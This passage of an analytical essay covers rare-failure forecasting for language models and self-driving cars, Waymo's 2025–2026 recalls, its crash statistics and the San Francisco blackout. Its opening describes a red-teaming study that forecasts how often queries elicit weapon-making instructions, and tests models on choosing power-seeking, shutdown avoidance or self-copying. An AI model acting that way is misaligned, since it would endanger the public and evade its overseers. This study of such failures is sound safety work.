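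Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% probability of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% probability. Between the two, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of 10%, and the worst in 100,000 has 32%. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

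Risk can also build up when no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

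The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of those errors were in tiny probabilities, since most of the tests measured the chance of one exact sentence. The average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was less than 0.02.

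A smaller test, closer to real use, counted any answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

The method also worked on behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the sample had made the model choose the bad answer more than half the time, the method's forecast for the worst set was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from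 what it does in practice.

The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the length of the forecast.

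The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so they don't account for users who adapt their attacks to the model. The paper suggests updating the forecasts with data from real use, which would reduce this problem. A harder problem is that developers have to define a behavior before they can measure how often it occurs. The method can reveal that an unexpected query produces chlorine gas instructions, but it can't forecast a type of harm that nobody has thought to check for.

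### Recognizing a failure

Every method here depends on recognizing failures. This is easy for deaths but harder for the milder events that testers use to get results sooner. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, examined driving models that score well on existing benchmarks. They compared the models' planned paths with those of expert drivers in 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset, looking for dangers that the expert's path didn't have.

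Added danger appeared in 65% of the paths from a model called Poutine and 51% of those from another, RAP, even though Poutine's paths were closer to the experts' on average. Even among the paths that people had rated highest in an earlier scoring system, 40% added some danger.

Sun and colleagues asked annotators to be cautious and count every plausible danger, including ones that might never lead to a crash, so these percentages are not crash rates. Even the three annotators from the research team agreed on only about 79% of scenes, and outside annotators were less consistent.

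Of the scenes flagged as dangerous for either model, 73% were flagged for both. For two unrelated sets of this size, the figure would be about 40%, so the models tended to have trouble in the same scenes. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about relying on two systems to fail independently.

Sun and colleagues explain each failure by sorting the dangers into 32 types drawn from California's driver handbook. Annotators first decide whether a path adds any danger, so they can flag a danger that isn't on the list if they recognize it.

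## Do repairs hold? Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Calculations of how fast find-and-fix works assume that a repaired failure stays fixed. Waymo's recalls are a way to check this on a real fleet. A recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that some vehicles have a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars and can update their software remotely, so a recalled car usually stays on the road. The company filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

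| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for a flooded road |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic |

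### Stopped school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, passing close to students who were getting off and then going by the bus's extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

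Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

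Waymo didn't explain in the filing why it had added the features to keep its cars out of the way of buses. San Francisco officials complained in 2023 that robotaxis were blocking buses and emergency vehicles, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Waymo robotaxi first responder tuv sud analysis* (2024), apparently a copy of an article from The Verge. If Waymo added the features in response to complaints like these, an earlier repair helped to cause the school-bus failures.

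The August release may not have caused every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents with Atlanta school buses "since May", which suggests that the earliest happened before the release and had another cause.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. The fix gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over not delaying it. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the cars now performed "better than human drivers" in this area. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school, and Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it would. Waymo replied that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software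 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin's school district issued a twentieth citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after the fix, though some may have happened while Waymo was still sending the fix out to its cars. The NTSB reports two more in January, one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

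In the other January case, on the 12th, a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer about the bus's signals. The software repair may well have worked that morning, because the car stopped before it asked for help. Wired reported in March 2026 that Austin's district had also tried to help train the cars. Koopman cites that attempt as retraining that didn't work.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair had been adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the repair. The fleet has driven much further since the repair than in the few months before it, so the repair could still have reduced the rate of incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations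 since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo's claim is stronger than it looks. The company knew of 12 citations for the original fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, a rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles. Between April and early November 2026, the fleet probably drove about 80 million miles while schools were in session. At the old rate, those miles would have brought more than 60 citations.

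There are two reasons to discount this comparison. A car gets a citation only if somebody notices the incident and reports it, and the first incident that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to one. Waymo also started its count just after the last citation, which makes any record look better. Most likely, the repair of November 2025 left much of the problem in place and later changes removed more of it.

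### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo reported in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept driving. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather.

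Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where those roads might flood. This narrows the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive. It protects passengers as long as the forecasts and maps are good enough, but a car that meets a flood anyway may still drive into it. NHTSA acknowledged the recall but told Waymo that it still had to describe the final remedy. Waymo's filing lists no second flood, but the company submitted it only 16 days after the first.

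The recall covers driverless systems dating back to March 2022, so Waymo's cars may have lacked the right response for four years before a flood exposed the problem. In July 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's total at over 100 million miles, with about two million more each week. At that rate, the cars had driven at least 180 million miles by the day of the flood.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. These were the first construction-zone problems listed in Waymo's June recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better information about closures.

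These changes weren't enough. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger on such a trip said he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up.

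Waymo took its cars off freeways again and changed the software. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The cars returned to freeways in July according to press accounts, but Waymo's filing says they began returning on 25 June. By 29 June, every driverless car had the new software.

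In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. Waymo's November filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their driverless operation there an "imminent hazard". The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes two of the incidents behind the order. Three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another failed to obey a police car slowing traffic on Highway 280.

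The dates of these two incidents are less certain than the date of the ban, which the DMV told Engadget took effect on 11 November (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates a construction-zone entry to 5 November and the encounter with police to 6 November. Rivers also says three cars entered a construction zone the day before the encounter with police. But the filing lists three cars for 9 November, so the Burlingame entries may have happened then.

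Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too and filed its second freeway recall on 19 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a repair, and the interim remedy was to stay off freeways.

The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days. Because the cars share software, several of them can make the same mistake at a single closure, so the 13 entries may be only a few separate failures. A fleet operator could prevent many such repeats by warning the other cars as soon as one makes a mistake, without having to improve how the cars drive.

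### Police hand signals

On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the often mocking car-news site AutoSpies, gives this account of Waymo's filing, and Reuters gives the same outline.

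Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is probably Waymo's report on the same crash, though it omits the day. It places the crash in Austin and adds that an officer had directed the other car into the intersection. Both cars needed towing, and Waymo reported no injuries.

Waymo cars were already having trouble with officers directing traffic in October 2024, when one in Austin ignored police outside a football game, according to the article copied on techyes.pages.dev.

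Waymo sent out the repair between mid-September and 6 November, so it reached the last cars almost six months after the crash. At four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 100 million miles in that time. The school-bus fix took eight weeks from the first known incident. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assumes immediate repair, but the fault revealed by the crash remained in some cars for months.

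It is too early to tell whether this repair has held. If SlashGear's date is right, one of Waymo's cars tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on the freeway on the same day the company finished sending out the repair. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. A human driver would understand that a moving patrol car and an officer waving at an intersection are both controlling traffic, even though they look nothing alike. The June software had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

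### Sorting the causes

None of these problems clearly involves a kind of situation that Waymo couldn't have anticipated. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out, and freeway construction is routine. The best candidate is the case of the hidden police officer. Obeying an officer and having a blocked view are both familiar, but together they require a car to act on an instruction from someone it can no longer see. This crash fits Koopman's argument that ordinary things combine in too many ways.

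The flood is a weaker candidate for a long-tail failure. Such flooding was very rare in Waymo's experience, but the car detected the water and then did the wrong thing. Similarly, the cars in the school-bus failures stopped and then drove on, and in some of the construction-zone entries they prioritized avoiding another hazard over the closure. In all three cases, the cars had at least some of the information they needed but weighed it badly.

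Waymo's repairs for school buses and construction zones changed how the software ranked two considerations. A repair like this may work when only those two conflict but fail when another factor is involved, such as a remote agent's answer. SlashGear mentions reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively. That could change many such rankings, but nobody has shown that it caused any of the recalls.

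The construction-zone problem is the clearest failure of find-and-fix. Waymo tried operational changes in April and new software in June, and the problem returned after both. A software update seems to have created most of the school-bus problem, and the first repair was incomplete. But two problems from earlier Waymo recalls listed by Geo News, predicting a towed vehicle's movement and detecting poles, don't appear among the five later recalls, which is weak evidence that those repairs held.

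Expansion to new roads and cities explains some of the failures better than others. Cars with no one on board could enter freeway construction zones only after Waymo allowed driverless trips on freeways. Driverless service was also new to San Antonio. In December 2025, KSAT was still asking Waymo whether the school-bus recall would delay the start of fully autonomous driving there, so the service was at most a few months old when the car drove into the flood. Waymo caused this drift itself by sending driverless cars to places where floods and closures already happened.

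But expansion doesn't explain why a repaired failure came back on Route 101 near Burlingame, because that stretch is in the San Francisco Bay Area, where seven cars had already entered closed lanes in May. Expansion may have made the repair harder to judge, though. In August 2026, Waymo enlarged its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week. That is almost four times the area Waymo covered in Atlanta in late 2025, and the expansion came in the middle of the six weeks when its cars were again entering closed lanes.

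Koopman could reply that each closure is a new kind of situation for the car. If the June repair didn't help with the October closures, those may have been different in kind from the spring ones, even though a highway worker would call them all lane closures. Waymo hasn't explained the autumn incidents in enough detail to rule this out. But even then, examples are not scarce, because road crews close freeway lanes all the time and a company can easily find a wide variety of closures to practice on.

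The recalls also overstate the share of failures that involve common situations. Regulators and companies usually act when they see a pattern, so a kind of failure that happens once rarely leads to a recall. The cars that drove over fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July led to none of these five recalls. There could be thousands of such failures, each too rare to cause a recall. The recalls can show that familiar situations still cause serious trouble, but they can't show that unfamiliar situations cause less trouble.

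In the identity for residual error, most of these failures belong to the failure rate on familiar kinds, which stays the same when M, the chance of meeting a new kind, falls. More driving in new places would not have prevented them. Koopman optimistically assumed that engineers repair each kind perfectly once they have seen it. Waymo's cars have entered construction zones or closed lanes on freeways at least 24 times without a lasting repair. If every kind of failure recurred this often before a lasting repair, Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound would be at least 24 times as high as with perfect repairs. The bound would still fall with more miles, provided that each repair eventually worked.

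### Waymo's own account

Waymo presents the recalls as part of a careful expansion. It described the November recalls as standard steps in expanding to more complex driving environments, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company attributes the closed-lane problem to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In June, it had called the construction zones "an area of improvement" and pointed out that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

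Waymo also stresses how little harm resulted. It reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, the car in the flood was empty, and the crash in May damaged only cars. The company says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The recalls don't contradict this, because a fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still handle a few situations badly.

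The claim of unusual circumstances is harder to accept. A car on a large freeway network will pass closed lanes regularly, and the DMV's spokesman called the entries "recurring incursions". These closures may have been unusual in some way, such as how the cones were placed, but a driver has to cope with badly placed cones too. Waymo had already blamed "inconsistent" construction signs when one of its cars drove in the oncoming lane in Phoenix in July 2024.

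The lack of injuries gives limited reassurance. Driving at speed through a construction zone is most dangerous when workers are in the car's path, and 24 entries without an injury are too few to establish how often that would happen. The method for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in eight such entries would injure someone.

### How long a repair has to hold

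California will lift its ban once Waymo has shown that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles on freeways. The autumn incidents give a rough idea of how much ordinary driving this would take. There were 11 in 40 days, so a repair that prevented 90% of them would leave about one every 36 days if the fleet drove as much on freeways as before. Showing with 95% confidence that a repair was at least this good would take about 109 days of freeway driving by the whole fleet without an incident, or longer if incidents came in clusters, as they did in the spring.

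The June repair may have come close to passing this test. The first incident Rivers reports from the filing was on 1 October, 98 days after the cars began returning to freeways. If there were none in between, a regulator reviewing the record at the end of September would have had good reason to think the problem was solved. The cars might have met fewer closures over the summer, or the repair might have worked on those closures but not on later ones.

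Waymo can't repeat the test with its whole fleet while its driverless cars are off the freeways. It plans to keep testing on freeways outside California with trained staff on board. A test fleet of 45 cars, about 1% of the total, would need 100 times as long, or roughly 30 years, if it drove the way the robotaxis do. Deliberately sending the test cars to closed lanes would be much faster, but it would cover only the types of closure someone chose to include.

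## How low the failure rate has fallen, and how low is low enough

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, even though some of the company's fixes have failed. Waymo publishes the comparison on its safety website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

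| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

There are too few serious crashes for the 95% reduction to be precise. Waymo says it had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies that about 58 were expected and 3 happened. Two of the 3 were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix, according to the figures for each city. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Even if the human figure were twice as high as it should be, the low end would still be about 70%.

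### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate benchmark crash rates from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the company's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road the cars use, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

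They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a fleet whose cars mostly collide with other people's cars.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

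Koopman's main complaint about such comparisons is that the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars without modern safety features. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he credits the industry with some progress toward a fair comparison but says it remains difficult. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them. The age of the cars is easier to account for. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which suggests that newer cars explain little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, so it isn't fully independent.

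The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The five cities also get almost no snow, so the record can't show how the cars would perform in it.

### Crashes that don't count

One Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto Highway 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that about two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

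Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so it would exclude this one even if it had happened on a city street. The rule is reasonable because police records don't list vehicles that nothing touched, so the benchmark also leaves out human drivers who cause crashes this way. But if robotaxis stop in strange places more often than people do, the rule leaves out more of the crashes they cause than of the crashes human drivers cause.

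Waymo also needs a police report before it classifies a crash as serious. If it can't get one before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown". Because the total is only three, one or two unknown cases could change the rate considerably.

The restriction to surface streets matters more. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its record is no evidence that its cars are safe on freeways, which California barred them from in November 2026.

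Nearly everything on Waymo's side of the comparison comes from the company itself, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, and it publishes files that let other researchers repeat the calculations. In its announcement of the figures through March 2026, Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

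### Falling or flat

Earlier releases can show whether the rate is still falling. The first row of this table comes from an example on Waymo's safety website, and the middle two come from Waymo's *From the road* (2026) of 19 March and 24 June.

| Miles driven | Fewer serious crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71.1 million | – | 71% | – |
| Over 170 million (to December 2025) | 92% | 83% | 82% |
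| Over 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The three percentages rise from 92% to 95%, but each implies a count of about three serious crashes. Waymo apparently recorded no new ones in the 101 million miles after December. At its earlier rate, it would have expected about 1.8, with about a one in six chance of none, so the apparent progress could easily be luck.

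Airbag crashes give better evidence of improvement. There were 34 in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and about 46 in the next 200 million, or 0.23 per million. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. But Waymo sometimes changes its methods, which may explain part of the drop. Since the end of 2025, the reductions in airbag and injury crashes have hardly changed.

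Each figure also covers the fleet's whole history, so a bad quarter would barely change it. Subtracting the March totals from the June ones suggests roughly 30 injury crashes between April and June, compared with a benchmark of about 160. That is again a reduction of a little over 80%, so the injury rate relative to human drivers has been flat.

Other people cause most of Waymo's remaining crashes, so a flat crash rate doesn't mean that its software has stopped improving. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone hit it from another direction in 24 more. Waymo's own data show a similar pattern. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

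The review describes about eight crashes to which the Waymo's behavior may have contributed, mostly by stopping suddenly or in the wrong place. In one, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A car should usually stay still after hitting someone, as the Cruise crash of 2023 showed, but this one should have moved off his foot. Eight crashes in more than 100 million miles is about one per 12 million miles. The reviewers relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes, which may favor the company.

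The injury rate is therefore a poor measure of residual error as defined earlier. It includes many crashes that no software could have avoided and leaves out mistakes that didn't hurt anyone, such as passing a stopped school bus. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving, but also disrupt emergency responses and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

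### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its serious category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted through June 2026 were fatal. The category omits freeway crashes, crashes without contact and those marked "unknown", so the count is incomplete.

At least one person has died since. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Dallas isn't one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison. In July, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured. Waymo told ABC7 San Francisco that another car had struck a pedestrian and then swerved into the Waymo (*Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Neither crash was obviously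 the Waymo's fault, but a comparison that ignores fault should count such crashes when they fall within its scope, and just one would raise a count of three by a third.

At the national rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Koopman says no company has enough data yet to draw a credible conclusion about fatality rates. Waymo points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result is a good reason to expect fewer of the deaths that human drivers cause, but the simulation can't measure new kinds of fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

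### More miles, more crashes

A failure rate can be close to zero while the number of failures is large and growing. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covers about 208 million miles a year. With its record so far, that means about two serious crashes and 140 injury crashes annually. A fleet ten times as large with the same rates would have about 23 and 1,400. If robotaxis drove all of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022, about 35,000 of them would be in serious crashes every year. (The uncertainty in a count of three makes this anything from about 7,000 to 103,000, even before allowing for freeways and snow.)

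To keep the number of crashes constant, a company would have to halve its crash rate every time its mileage doubled. But the number of crashes it prevents also grows with mileage. Human drivers would have about 45 serious crashes over Waymo's 208 million miles, so the fleet avoids about 42 a year. People can see the two crashes that happened but can't identify who would have been in the ones that were avoided.

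Rare events also become routine in a large fleet. Waymo describes 220 million miles as more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. By that measure, its cars now drive about four and a half lifetimes every week. Something that happens to a typical driver once in a lifetime happens to the fleet four or five times a week.

Crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, as of 19 November. Without each company's mileage, we can't tell from these counts whether Waymo is more dangerous than its rivals. Many such crashes are also trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

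### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they worked well in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that the agents fell behind. Some cars waited in intersections with their hazard lights on.

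According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and at 5:55 Waymo suspended its service. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

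Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to move the car, which city officials said happened with more than 60 cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

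A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose agents can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars get a prompt reply. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. Stalled cars then make the problem worse by blocking others. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and suggests that this is hard to untangle if the company treats each car as independent.

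Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cellular network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo blames the surge in requests. Both may have contributed, though it is hard to see how a car without a connection could have added to the surge.

A dark traffic light was a familiar situation that a single car usually handled well, but hundreds of cars reaching dark lights at the same time was new. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem, however many miles the tests covered.

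Koopman calls this a common-cause failure. Human drivers react to a strange event in different ways, but "computer drivers all react the same way", he told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 2% chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars stall independently, about 20 stall each day, and more than 40 almost never do. If a shared weakness causes the stalls, no cars stall on most days, but all 1,000 stall on one day in 50. Both cases average 20 stalls a day, but only the second would bring a city's traffic to a halt.

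Koopman and Widen had raised this risk in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They described a group of robotaxis that got stuck in San Francisco in 2023, reportedly because concertgoers elsewhere had overloaded the phone network, and asked what would happen if an earthquake or other disaster knocked out communications or traffic signals.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests. This fix should work for any similar outage, not just on the streets affected in December, but it removes a human check from the cars' decisions. It also doesn't cover every way a crowd of robotaxis can get stuck. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos were stranded in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's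 *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He has proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercise that American airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to simulate, such as a wrong phone number. City officials did have trouble reaching Waymo in December.

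### Harm that an average can hide

A stalled car that nobody hits adds nothing to a crash rate, even if it delays a fire truck. Waymo's figures also classify each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that killed ten people would count the same as one that seriously injured a single person. These limitations matter if harm is heavy-tailed, with a few rare events causing much of the total.

Suppose a fleet's ordinary crashes kill two people a year, and human drivers would kill ten over the same distance. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance of a shared failure that kills 500, perhaps because thousands of stalled cars block ambulances after an earthquake. The shared failure adds an average of ten deaths a year, which brings the fleet's average to 12, or 20% more than human drivers. But there is an 82% chance that no such failure happens in a given decade, and the fleet would then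 seem to cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers.

These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that robotaxis are this dangerous. But ten years of excellent crash statistics would not rule out that level of danger. A company would have to look for shared failures directly, for example by running rehearsals and limiting how many cars get a software update at once.

### Is beating human drivers enough?

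The argument for accepting robotaxis that are merely safer than human drivers is that more people would be hurt while waiting for better ones. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes a year on a set of routes. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent ten a year, so waiting ten years for cars that are 90% safer would mean 100 more crashes. If the better cars would arrive just as soon either way, waiting has no benefit to offset those crashes. Waymo's cars are already much more than 10% safer, and the company estimates that they prevent a serious crash about every eight days.

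Waymo says on its website that its crash data show a benefit but aren't meant to establish what is "safe enough". The company decides that before each release through a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Koopman agrees that robotaxis should cause no more harm than human drivers, but regards this as a minimum. He imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers and cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this. He argues that it matters who gets hurt and how, as well as how many people do.

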